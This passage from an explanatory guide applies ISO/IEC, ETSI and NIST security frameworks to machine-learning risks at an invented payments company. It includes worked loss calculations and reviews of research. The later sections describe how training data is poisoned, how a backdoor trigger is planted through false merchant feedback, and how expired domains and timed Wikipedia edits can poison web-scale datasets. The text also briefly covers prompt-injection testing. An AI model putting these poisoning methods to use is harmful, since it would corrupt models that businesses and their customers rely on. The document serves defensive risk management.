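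The inventory also reveals risks that people would not think of by imagining scenarios. For example, a workshop on fraudsters and rivals would probably concentrate on the production servers and overlook the 520 checkpoints on the research cluster. A workshop that considers only attackers will also miss accidents. ISO/IEC includes unintentional human acts and technical causes among the sources of risk, and a programming error that swaps the labels "fraud" and "legitimate" could do as much damage as deliberate poisoning.

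ISO27001security notes that an organisation can also work from scenarios and from the controls in Annex A, and that combining all the approaches may be costly but has advantages. The payments company can probably afford a half-day workshop on events, followed by a review of the inventory. The workshop should include the merchant services clerk who found the 40 accounts odd.

### A worked example with invented figures

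The payments company can now compare two risks, extraction of the classifier and poisoning through merchant feedback. All figures in this example are invented.

The company estimates the yearly probability of extraction at 0.10 to 0.30. A rival could use the copied model to sell scores at a lower price. If 500 of the 5,000 customers left, each worth 8,000 euros, the company would lose 4 million euros. It estimates the yearly probability of poisoning at 0.02 to 0.20 and the loss at 6 million euros. Nine weeks of extra fraud at 20,000 euros a day would account for 1.26 million euros of that, and compensation and lost contracts for the rest.

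ISO/IEC's definition of the level of risk doesn't fix how to combine likelihood and consequences. The usual choice is to multiply:

expected yearly loss = yearly probability × loss

| | Extraction | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Loss if it happens | 4 million euros | 6 million euros |
| Expected yearly loss | 0.4 to 1.2 million euros | 0.12 to 1.2 million euros |
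| Yearly saving if a control halves the probability | 200,000 to 600,000 euros | 60,000 to 600,000 euros |
| Saving minus the control's yearly cost of 150,000 euros | 50,000 to 450,000 euros | −90,000 to 450,000 euros |

Either risk could be the larger one. Across the ranges given, extraction could cost anywhere from a third as much as poisoning to ten times as much. Poisoning is the larger risk whenever its probability is more than two-thirds that of extraction. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are independent, this happens in about 37 per cent of cases. Reporting only the midpoints, 0.8 million for extraction and 0.66 million for poisoning, hides the uncertainty about which risk is larger.

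The decision about controls is easier. Suppose that for each risk the company can buy a control that costs 150,000 euros a year and halves the probability. For extraction, the control saves more than it costs throughout the range, so the company can buy it without knowing the probability any better. For poisoning, it pays in only part of the range. The company can calculate the probability at which a control just pays for itself:

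break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the probability removed × loss)

This gives a break-even probability of 0.05 for poisoning, so the company only has to find out whether to expect poisoning more or less often than once in twenty years. For extraction, the break-even probability is 0.075, which is below the range.

The assumption that a control halves the probability matters as much as the probability itself. ISO/IEC notes that controls may not always have the effect an organisation intends or assumes. If each control removes only a quarter of the probability, the break-even probabilities double to 0.15 for extraction and 0.10 for poisoning, and the control against extraction no longer pays for itself across its whole probability range.

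A control can also pay for itself and still leave too much risk. Halving the probability of extraction still leaves an expected loss of 200,000 to 600,000 euros a year. This exceeds the company's limit of 250,000 euros unless the original probability was below 0.125. The commercial director would then need a further control or the board's agreement.

Expected loss is an average, which can be misleading for rare events. At the bottom of its range, poisoning has an expected loss of 120,000 euros a year, but the company loses nothing in most years and 6 million in a bad year. A company with reserves of 3 million might not survive that, so it would be sensible to add a criterion for the largest single loss it can bear.

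### Early attempts to score attacks

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published a risk-management framework, a scoring system and a survey that look like possible sources for the probabilities in the example.

In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) argue that existing risk frameworks don't extend naturally to attacks on machine learning. They name the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 as an established method for making risk analysis repeatable, but don't derive their calculations from it. Their framework assesses how well an organisation has implemented its security measures.

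An assessor rates each measure from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and from 0 to 5 for how much it covers each asset. Multiplying the two ratings gives the measure's points for that asset, and the measure's weight is its share of all the points. The assessor then multiplies the weight by a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the organisation has implemented the measure.

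Breier and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented organisation with three measures and four assets. At one asset, a secure data store gets 2 × 2 = 4 points for preventing breaches of confidentiality, and robust model training gets 4 × 5 = 20. Dividing each by the total of 24 gives weights of 0.17 and 0.83. An organisation that had fully implemented the data store and half implemented robust training would score about 0.58 out of 1.

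This calculation doesn't include the probability of an attack, so a company that criminals attack every day gets the same score as an obscure one with the same assets and controls. The weights can also make weak protection look strong. Another asset in the example relies on the data store alone, so full implementation would give it a perfect score for availability, although the store's preventive contribution to availability is only 1 out of 5. The framework is a reasonable way to find neglected controls, but the payments company cannot use it to determine whether the probability of poisoning is above or below 0.05.

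*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for scoring attacks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to grade software flaws. Eight experts in machine-learning attacks and cybersecurity compared pairs of attributes on a nine-level scale, judging, for example, whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain similar data or to manipulate a sensor. Experts whose own answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong.

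The scores measure severity. An attack scores high if it needs little access or knowledge and does serious harm. The experts gave more weight to what the attacker needs than to the attack's impact or success rate. Model extraction through queries scored among the highest, as did kinds of evasion in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions. Poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

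At the payments company, every merchant can do that by submitting feedback. The main reason for the low score therefore doesn't apply, and a company that copied the ranking would underestimate its exposure. The poisoning techniques that Bitton and colleagues scored also require the attacker to have the model, or a substitute for it, to calculate which records would mislead the model most. A merchant who reports stolen-card payments as legitimate needs neither, though he may need to submit more records for the same effect.

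Bitton and colleagues allow for such differences by separating the fixed qualities of an attack from those that depend on where the model is running. They also extended MulVAL, an open-source program that finds the sequences of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal in a given network. Their extension adds the parts of a machine-learning system, so the program can distinguish altering a training file from altering any other file. This would help the company trace how an intruder could get at the labels, but, like the severity scores, it doesn't show how often attacks happen.

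### What practitioners have met and what they fear

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, comes closer to measuring how often attacks occur. Of the respondents, 17.3 per cent reported that their AI systems had been circumvented in some way. Many of the cases they described were ordinary security incidents, such as data breaches, or were unclear. Only five respondents (3.6 per cent of the total) described an attack on machine learning itself.

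Three of the five described evasion and two described poisoning. Some of these are doubtful, since the two people who reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles weren't sure anybody had caused them deliberately. The clearest case of poisoning came from inside the business. Employees of a partner firm who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. The payments company also relies on external annotators, and participants in a workshop on fraudsters would probably miss this motive.

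In the survey, 17.2 per cent of participants considered an attack within the next twelve months likely or very likely, while 49.6 per cent considered it unlikely or very unlikely. They feared poisoning most. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low score that Bitton's experts gave it, because participants judged how relevant an attack was to their own work, and their reasons varied with their circumstances. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given by 14 people, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. Seven dismissed model theft because outsiders couldn't query the model, but neither reason applies to the payments company.

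These figures can't be used directly as a probability. Two cases of poisoning among 139 people is 1.4 per cent, close to the bottom of the company's range, but the survey didn't limit past attacks to a single year, and it counted people rather than companies. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, which may have led to an underestimate. The survey also misses attacks that nobody noticed. It didn't ask about prompt injection, so it is little help in assessing the support assistant.

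Grosse and colleagues also found nothing that predicted which organisations had been attacked. They tested the organisation's size, its sector and how long it had used machine learning, and none had a statistically significant effect. The incidents were too few to rule out an effect, but the result means the company can't look up an attack rate for medium-sized payments firms.

### CORTEX and STRIDE-AI

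More recent methods try to supply better data or a more systematic way of finding threats. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) bases a risk score on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, which it sorts into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It multiplies likelihood by impact, applies a formula that gives extra weight to severe outcomes, and then adjusts for factors such as where the system operates and the risk that remains after treatment.

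CORTEX also includes a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from the uncertain ranges. For the payments company, this would show the spread of possible losses instead of a single score. With the two ranges in the worked example, poisoning would be the larger risk in about 37 per cent of runs, matching the calculation. The simulation would also assume that all the values are equally likely, so repeating it 10,000 times wouldn't make the ranges more accurate.

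An incident database is a better source than memory for identifying what can go wrong, but a weak one for estimating how often, because it doesn't show how many systems ran all year without an incident. Thirty recorded cases of poisoning imply a yearly probability of 0.03 if 1,000 comparable systems were exposed for a year, and 0.0003 if 100,000 were. Reporting is also uneven, since a company that discovers a copy of its model on the market may choose not to disclose it.

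*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, a list that software developers have long used. The list covers six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name. An analyst diagrams how data moves through the system, goes through the list at each point where data crosses from one level of trust to another, and sketches how an attack could unfold there.

| Threat in STRIDE | Version in STRIDE-AI | Example at the payments company |
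|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake scoring interface collects customers' payment details |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | False feedback teaches the classifier to pass stolen cards |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Somebody switches off the logs, and nobody can trace a score to a model version |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reveal details of the training records |
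| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Costly inputs slow the assistant down for everyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A user gets the assistant to ignore its rules |

The list prompts an analyst to consider poisoning wherever training data enters, which partly offsets the weakness of the asset-based approach. But an analyst who used only the six rows could overlook model extraction, perhaps the company's largest risk, because it has no row of its own. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz mention it elsewhere, as model stealing, among the threats to the part of the system that stores and runs the model.

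They score each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and describe this as consistent with ISO/IEC 27005. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything below 6 is low. Likelihood means how easy an attack is. An attack that needs large resources and has no public tools gets 1, and one that a beginner can carry out with automated tools gets 5.

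Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI on a single chatbot, built on the language model Llama-3-8b and running in an isolated environment. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five types and ran each three times, and two reviewers judged the answers. The attacks succeeded in 80 per cent of cases at first and in 15 per cent after two changes to how the chatbot handled incoming text. The risk score fell from 20 to 10.

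The result shows that the method identified a real weakness and that the changes helped. It doesn't test the risk scores, because 80 per cent is the share of attempts that succeed, and the company also needs to know how often somebody will try. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scoring relies heavily on the analyst's judgement and propose a study with several assessors. At the payments company, one analyst might give feedback poisoning a likelihood of 2 because the attack requires approved merchant accounts, while another might give it 4 because it requires no technical skill. With an impact of 5, the first score would make the risk medium and the second would make it critical.

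### Whether such scores are only guesses

The evidence mostly supports the objection that all these numbers are guesses, since nobody knows how often such attacks happen. Severity scores don't include frequency, the survey found five attacks but could not show which organisations were prone to them, and incident databases don't record how many systems were exposed.

The company's own history is only weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Suppose it knows of no poisoning in the past five years. Even if the yearly probability were 0.20, the top of the range, the chance of five years without poisoning would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The company may also have missed an attack. Extraction is especially hard to detect because the attacker's queries can look like those of a good customer.

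The usual reply is that ranges and rankings can guide spending even when nobody knows the exact figures. The worked example supports this for ranges. The control against extraction is worth its cost at every probability from 0.10 to 0.30, so the company doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 0.15 or 0.25 before buying it. A company that refuses to estimate still relies on an implicit estimate. If it rejects the control for poisoning because of its cost, it is acting as though the probability were below 0.05.

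The reply is weaker on ranking, because whether extraction or poisoning ranks higher depends on where the values fall within their ranges. Ranking is reliable only when the ranges are far apart. If a brief outage of the interface has a yearly probability of 0.30 to 0.60 and costs 50,000 euros, its expected loss is 15,000 to 30,000 euros, so it ranks below both extraction and poisoning whatever their exact probabilities. The finance director is also right to distrust scores from 1 to 5 in close cases, since a "10" alone doesn't show how uncertain it is.

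The ends of the ranges are matters of judgement. If the true probability of extraction were 0.05, the control would lose the company 50,000 euros a year. The company could widen the range, but a range of 0.01 to 0.50 would no longer settle the decision. It would do better to have two or three people estimate separately, record the reasons for each end of the range, and concentrate on whether the break-even probability could fall inside it. For poisoning, the break-even probability does fall inside the range, so more evidence would help. An analyst could spend a week searching old feedback for groups of new merchants with suspiciously similar reports. This would cost perhaps 2,000 euros, which is worth spending before a decision about 150,000 euros a year.

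### When to repeat the assessment

Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, as quoted in a guide by the consultancy High Table, requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. The payments company changes its classifier every week. If each new version counted as a significant change, the company would have to do 52 assessments a year, and people would soon start copying the previous week's answers.

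ISO/IEC 27005 offers a way around this by separating risk assessment into a strategic and an operational cycle. The organisation reconsiders its assets, the sources of risk and the possible consequences in the strategic cycle, which runs at longer intervals or after major changes. It reviews and updates particular risk scenarios and their treatment in the shorter operational cycle.

The company could carry out a full assessment once a year and review the poisoning and extraction scenarios every three months. Routine retraining with the usual sources and settings wouldn't trigger further assessment, but a new source of feedback, a change in the definition of "fraud" or a move to daily retraining would. So would opening merchant accounts to online applicants without an identity check, although the people who decide on that may not realise that it affects the classifier.

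## Choosing controls and recording the choice

The risk assessment gives the payments company a list of risks in order of priority, each with an owner. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 covers the next stage, in which the company chooses controls, records its reasons and gets the risk owners to accept the risk that remains.

### The steps of clause 6.1.3

The company first selects a treatment option for each risk. The four usual options are to avoid the risk by giving up the activity that causes it, change it with controls, share it with another party such as an insurer, or accept it. The payments company chooses controls for the risk of poisoning through merchant feedback. It could avoid this risk by no longer training on feedback, but the classifier would soon be out of date. Insurance might pay for some of the extra fraud but wouldn't bring back lost customers.

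The company then determines all the controls needed to carry out the chosen option. It has to consider them together, because two controls may be enough where neither is enough alone. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the yearly probability of poisoning was 0.02 to 0.20 and the loss was 6 million euros. One available control costs 150,000 euros a year and halves the probability. Suppose a second control costs 50,000 euros a year and reduces the loss to 2 million euros by letting the company find and replace a faulty version within one week instead of nine.

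| Controls in place | Expected yearly loss that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 120,000 to 1.2 million euros |
| First control (halves the probability) | 60,000 to 600,000 euros |
| Second control (limits the loss) | 40,000 to 400,000 euros |
| Both | 20,000 to 200,000 euros |

Only the two controls together keep the expected loss below the company's limit of 250,000 euros at every probability in the range. The second control saves at least 80,000 euros a year, so it always pays for itself. The first is harder to justify once the second has reduced the loss from 6 million euros to 2 million. It halves the probability of a loss and costs 150,000 euros a year, so it now pays for itself only if the probability is above 0.15, up from 0.05. The company may still need it, because without it the expected loss exceeds the limit whenever the probability is above 0.125.

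Third, the company compares its controls with those in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one. Fourth, it writes the Statement of Applicability. Fifth, it draws up a risk treatment plan, which should at least include who will put each control in place and by when.

Finally, the risk owners approve the plan and accept the residual risks. The head of the fraud-detection business owns the poisoning risk, and the security manager can't sign on that person's behalf. The owner should see the largest single loss as well as the average, because a successful attack would still cost 2 million euros with both controls in place.

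### Annex A as a check against omissions

Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation determines its controls before it consults Annex A. According to the notes to the clause, an organisation may design its own controls or take them "from any source", and the list in Annex A is not exhaustive. The certification body DQS also interprets the notes as allowing organisations to select additional measures from elsewhere.

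AI-specific controls enter a certified system through the Statement of Applicability. Suppose the company decides that it must screen merchant feedback before each training run. Annex A has no such control, so the company adds one to its Statement. This turns an optional recommendation into one of the company's own requirements. Its internal auditors must then check the screening, because clause 9.2 covers the organisation's own requirements for its ISMS as well as those of the standard.

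If the company worked in the opposite order, starting with a spreadsheet of the 93 controls and marking each one as applicable or not, it would probably end up with good passwords, backups and supplier contracts for the classifier, but nothing to deal with false reports from real merchants. This method is quick, and for a payroll server the result may be much the same as starting with the risks.

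Even in the right order, the comparison finds only omissions that Annex A covers. If the company has forgotten to withdraw access rights from people who leave, comparing its controls with control 5.18 will reveal the omission. But the comparison is unlikely to help if the risk assessment missed the 40 false merchant accounts, because no control in Annex A deals specifically with authorised data that teaches a model the wrong thing. A company could therefore make the comparison conscientiously, obtain a certificate and still have no control against this kind of poisoning. It can reduce the danger by also comparing its controls with a list of attacks on AI, which ISO/IEC 27001 permits but does not require.

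The Statement of Applicability records the necessary controls, why they were included, whether each is in place, and why any Annex A control was left out. ISMS Owner's *Statement of Applicability*, a practical guide, says that the requirement to write the document is clear but its purpose is less clear. One use is to let people who weren't in the meetings, such as a new risk owner or an important customer, see what the company decided and question it.

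The document can list a control before the company has put it in place, so a long list doesn't prove that the company is protected. The company has to justify leaving out a control only if the control is in Annex A. For example, it could exclude control 8.30, on outsourced development, by explaining that it writes all its own software, but it wouldn't have to explain why it ignored another publication's recommendation about poisoning. Although the company can exclude Annex A controls, it has to meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 if it claims conformity.

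### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090:2026 is the obvious candidate for the second comparison because it belongs to the same family and deals with attacks on AI. ISO/IEC began work on it in 2022 and published it in October 2026 as a guidance standard. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent description with commentary, lists three main clauses. Clause 5 covers applying information security, clause 6 covers how an AI system might be compromised, and clause 7 covers the mitigations and how they interact with threats and with one another.

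One control can make another less worthwhile, as in the worked example, or less effective. For instance, if the company keeps fewer query logs to protect payment details, it has less evidence for detecting model extraction.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats. As well as poisoning, evasion, model theft, model inversion and prompt injection, ISO27001security names two that need some explanation:

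- In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. At the payments company, this could reveal that a certain merchant had reported fraud.
- In output injection, the harmful content is in the model's answer and affects whatever processes that answer next. If the support assistant's replies went straight into a database, a reply could carry a malicious command.

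Each threat gets about a page, with a description, the possible consequences of an attack, and advice on how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough to keep an assessor from overlooking a threat, but hardly enough for the company to decide how many similar reports from new merchants should count as suspicious. The extensive reference list includes academic research and practical advice from other bodies.

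Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to assets. It is unrelated to Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, so the payments company should write out the full name when it refers to either. The mapping should be useful alongside the asset inventory, because the owner of an asset such as labels or weights can look up the attacks on it. Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The company can skip Annex C unless it starts training with other firms.

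ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely leaving out accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power problems, and threats from insiders at the organisations that develop and use AI. When Bezombes and colleagues listed the project in March 2023, its working title referred to "security threats and failures", which became "security threats and compromises" in the published title. The change fits the criticism, because "failures" would have included accidents more naturally, but it doesn't show why the committee narrowed the subject.

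For the payments company, the gap includes a programming error that swaps the labels "fraud" and "legitimate", and a data scientist who copies the weights before joining a competitor. A company that used ISO/IEC 27090 as its only list of threats could miss both. The gap is less serious for a company that also works through Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, where control 5.3 separates conflicting duties and control 6.1 covers background checks on job candidates. ISO/IEC 27090 is also written from the system owner's point of view, so it doesn't deal with criminals who use somebody else's AI system to improve their attacks.

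ISO27001security also objects to the emphasis on detecting attacks, because this might suggest that controls can't work against an attack nobody has noticed. Active responses such as blocking an account may indeed depend on detection, but encrypted weights remain useless to a thief even if the company never learns of the theft.

### The ETSI standard and the NIST drafts

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have also worked on securing AI. The three documents below differ in purpose and especially in how finished they are.

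ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. Each principle contains short provisions, which are requirements if they use "shall" and recommendations if they use "should". Most principles list the groups they primarily apply to. The payments company is a developer because it creates and adapts models, a system operator because it runs them, and a data custodian because it controls the data they use.

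Under the ETSI standard, an operator "shall" log what users and the system do but only "should" analyse those logs for signs of poisoning, so a company could meet the requirement with logs that nobody reads. The standard does require AI systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure as well as attacks, so it covers some of the accidents that ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out.

ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. It helps a risk owner to know this before accepting a residual risk. If the head of the fraud-detection business is used to ordinary software, they may see a remaining probability of one successful attack in ten years as a sign of poor work, when it may be the best the available controls can achieve.

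ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle. It is formally a European Standard, though ETSI encourages other countries to adopt it. Experts from national standards bodies in over 30 European countries had the chance to comment on it. ETSI expects the standard to lower compliance costs for businesses but gives no figures. The companion guide, TR 104 128, may be more immediately useful to the payments company because one of its examples is a medium-sized software company with a machine-learning system that detects fraud.

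NIST's first document is a profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to a particular subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns the classifier's security. The profile arranges its recommendations by the framework's outcomes, under the functions govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It is not intended to replace existing frameworks.

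The second is a series of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to particular circumstances. In an annotated outline for the first volume, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems, and adds what the organisation should consider for AI.

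NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using single agents, using groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The payments company would probably need three of them, because it runs a generative assistant and a predictive classifier and develops models itself.

| | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's profile | NIST's overlays |
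|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AI models and systems throughout their life, and the parties responsible for them | An organisation's priorities for security where AI is involved | Controls in SP 800-53, adapted to five uses of AI |
| Force | Voluntary standard with requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") | Voluntary guidance | Guidelines for putting controls into practice |
| Level of detail | 13 principles with short provisions, but no numerical limits | Recommendations for each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework | Notes on each control, with the stage of the model's life, assumptions and related attacks |
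| Status today | Published in December 2025, with 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national adoption | Preliminary draft of December 2025; comments under review | Outline of January 2026 for the first volume; NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 |

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlays from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On NIST's project page, the profile is now the *Cyber SI Profile*. The new names may confuse readers, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, but here it also covers an ordinary fraud classifier. NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so anyone searching for them has to use both names.

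The overlays also appear to be late. In January, NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. As of October, the project page has nothing newer than the January outline. For the profile, NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments. A company that needs a stable text this year would do better to use EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090 and treat the NIST drafts as a source of ideas.

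### Two entries for the payments company

The outline is already a good source of ideas for applying ordinary controls to machine learning. For example, the control on least privilege gives people only the access they need. NIST extends it to services, models and pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data and train models. It suggests giving each training pipeline, each service that runs a model and each program that monitors one a separate identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

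The payments company can apply this to control 5.15 in Annex A, on access control. For its added control, it can use a provision in EN 304 223 under which organisations have to check and clean data and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. The two entries in its Statement of Applicability might then look like this:

| | Annex A control | Added control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.15 Access control | ML-1 Screening of merchant feedback |
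| Source | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A, read with NIST's notes on least privilege | ETSI EN 304 223, provision 5.2.1-4.1 |
| Why the company needs it | Anyone who can change the labels can change what the classifier learns, and anyone who can copy the weights can run it | Merchants are allowed to submit feedback, so access control doesn't stop false reports |
| What the company does | Gives each program its own account. The training program can read the feedback store but not change it, and the scoring service can read only the current weights | Looks for groups of new merchants with similar reports before each run, and holds back suspicious records. Training starts only after the data owner approves the batch |
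| In place? | Production servers: yes. Research cluster: no, due in March | No, due in February |

ISO/IEC requires only the control, the reason for including it and whether it is in place. The other rows make the entries easier to check. An auditor can ask for the data owner's approval of the last ten batches or try to change a feedback record from the training program's account. Neither test would be possible if the entry read "we protect training data against poisoning".

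The answers in the last row are useful to the risk owner, the head of the fraud-detection business. The company calculated the residual risk using a lower probability of poisoning that it won't reach until February. Until then, the risk owner has to accept the higher risk or ask for a temporary measure, such as leaving out feedback from merchants who joined in the past month.

The added control also helps against accidents. ETSI's definition of cleaning data includes removing errors and inconsistencies as well as malicious content, so the control should also catch a batch in which a bug has swapped the labels. This is a good reason to describe the control by what it checks rather than by the attack that prompted it.

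### Whether the general standards are enough

The two entries illustrate a disagreement about how much AI security needs its own controls. Writing for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues, who treat poisoning as a form of data manipulation, argued that general standards can cover AI if they come with guidance. They suggested that this guidance could be published separately or added to existing standards. ISO/IEC 27090 is now a separate document of roughly this kind.

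The first entry supports their view, because control 5.15 needed no new wording, only an explanation that a training program is a user whose access the company should restrict. NIST's outline supports it more broadly. NIST worked through 11 controls as examples without changing their wording. It added explanations to all of them and, in one case, a recommendation on how often to scan for vulnerabilities. The 48 further controls it proposed for the overlay also come from the existing catalogue.

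Such an explanation can broaden a control considerably, as in NIST's example of preventing exfiltration. This ordinarily means stopping people from moving data out of a network, but NIST extends it to information about a model or its training data that leaks through normal use of the application. The control then covers model extraction, whereas a security team that read only the original wording would probably have looked for large file transfers.

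However, the evidence from NIST applies less well to ISO/IEC 27001, because SP 800-53 is a much longer and more detailed catalogue than Annex A. SP 800-53 has separate controls for the provenance of components and for checking inputs, and it includes differential privacy, which adds random noise to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. An organisation that starts from Annex A has fewer controls to reinterpret and is more likely to need new ones. NIST has also asked reviewers whether the overlays need controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

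The comparison of poisoning with data manipulation also has a weakness. It suits an intruder who alters labels in the feedback store, because controls on access and changes are meant to stop that, but it suits the 40 merchants less well because they don't alter existing data. Quality checks on incoming data can help, but Bezombes and colleagues take these from ISO 9001, which is outside the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The second entry in the table is therefore hard to derive from Annex A alone.

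Bezombes and colleagues acknowledged that guidance has limits. Besides the difficulties with lineage and testing, they noted that research on poisoning and evasion was still developing and its results were often not comparable, so it wasn't always clear which defences worked under which conditions. This also limits the case for new controls, because a standards body can require a company to screen its training data but can't sensibly prescribe a particular method before anyone knows how well it works.

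Others have argued that organisations need additional controls. Pötsch cites Junklewitz and colleagues, who in 2023 recommended adding AI-specific security controls to a foundation of ISO/IEC 27001. Pötsch also cites Kalodanis and colleagues, who in 2024 examined why AI needs special controls and favoured extending the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Both groups addressed compliance with the EU AI Act. Neither position rejects the general standards, so the disagreement is mainly about how much an organisation has to add to them.

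Pötsch tried to answer that question for IT-Grundschutz, the ISO/IEC 27001-compatible security framework of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). An organisation using it describes its systems with ready-made modules, each containing requirements for a particular subject, such as backups or cloud services. The general framework is therefore sufficient for an AI system if the existing modules can describe it completely, and any part they can't describe needs a new module.

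For the comparison, Pötsch identified common uses of classical and generative AI and the infrastructure, data, models and processes they involve, then matched these with the modules in the 2023 edition. A risk analysis then determined what any new modules should contain. The benchmark was another ENISA publication from 2023, a framework of good cybersecurity practices for AI.

Existing modules covered a good deal, including data protection, backups, cloud use, outsourcing and general software. Pötsch proposed four new ones for the remainder:

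- AI cyber governance covers the rules for introducing, using and monitoring AI services.
- Data covers training data and the information that accompanies it, such as sources, quality measures and usage logs.
- AI model covers risks to the models themselves, including manipulation.
- AI platform covers the secure setup and operation of AI services over their whole life.

The result partly supports both sides, because much of an AI system fitted the existing modules but its data and models did not fit completely. Four is a somewhat arbitrary number of modules. Another author could have divided the same requirements into three or six, and the paper describes each module in a paragraph without listing its requirements. The choice of comparison also affects the result, because a framework written for AI is likely to cover subjects that a general catalogue lacks.

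A module would still have a practical advantage over guidance. If the BSI added one for AI models, an organisation describing its systems with IT-Grundschutz would come across the requirements as soon as it got to its first AI model. Under clause 6.1.3, the payments company has to think of consulting an AI-specific list on its own.

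## Protecting training data and downloaded models from poisoning

The payments company's Statement of Applicability now contains two controls against poisoning: access control and screening of merchant feedback. How well they work depends on what an attacker wants the model to do and how the poison reaches it.

### What poisoning does to a model

One false record among 200,000 hardly affects the classifier, but several hundred that push its weights in the same direction can.

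An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, for example by submitting wrong labels at random. ISO/IEC 27090 covers this, and ISO27001security gives the example of feeding false information to a competitor's AI system to harm it. The payments company would notice more missed fraud and more blocked customers everywhere.

An attacker can also make the model fail on cases they choose. If a fraudster reports stolen-card payments at one online electronics shop as legitimate, the classifier may learn to classify payments at that shop as legitimate while scoring all others as before.

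To plant a back door, the attacker also chooses a trigger, the signal that activates it. The fraudster might put the same odd order reference on several hundred stolen-card payments and report them as legitimate. After retraining, the classifier could give a low score to any payment with that reference. Nobody else uses the reference, so the model behaves normally for other customers and in tests.

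### Three routes into the model

Poison can enter through an unauthorised change to stored data, such as an intruder altering labels in the feedback store. It can also enter through a permitted channel, such as the one the 40 false merchants use, or inside a pre-trained model. The publisher of the support assistant's language model could have poisoned it deliberately or unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages.

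*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could get data into a large training set, which earlier research had assumed. Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user of a list downloaded the images separately. When the owner of a web domain let it lapse, anyone could buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For 60 dollars, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million.

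To find out whether people still downloaded from these lists, the researchers bought some expired domains, returned only error messages and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases.

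Carlini and colleagues' other attack used ordinary Wikipedia edits, which anyone is allowed to make. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live site. English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot reached it, and the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently. The researchers also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already exploited expired domains and found none.

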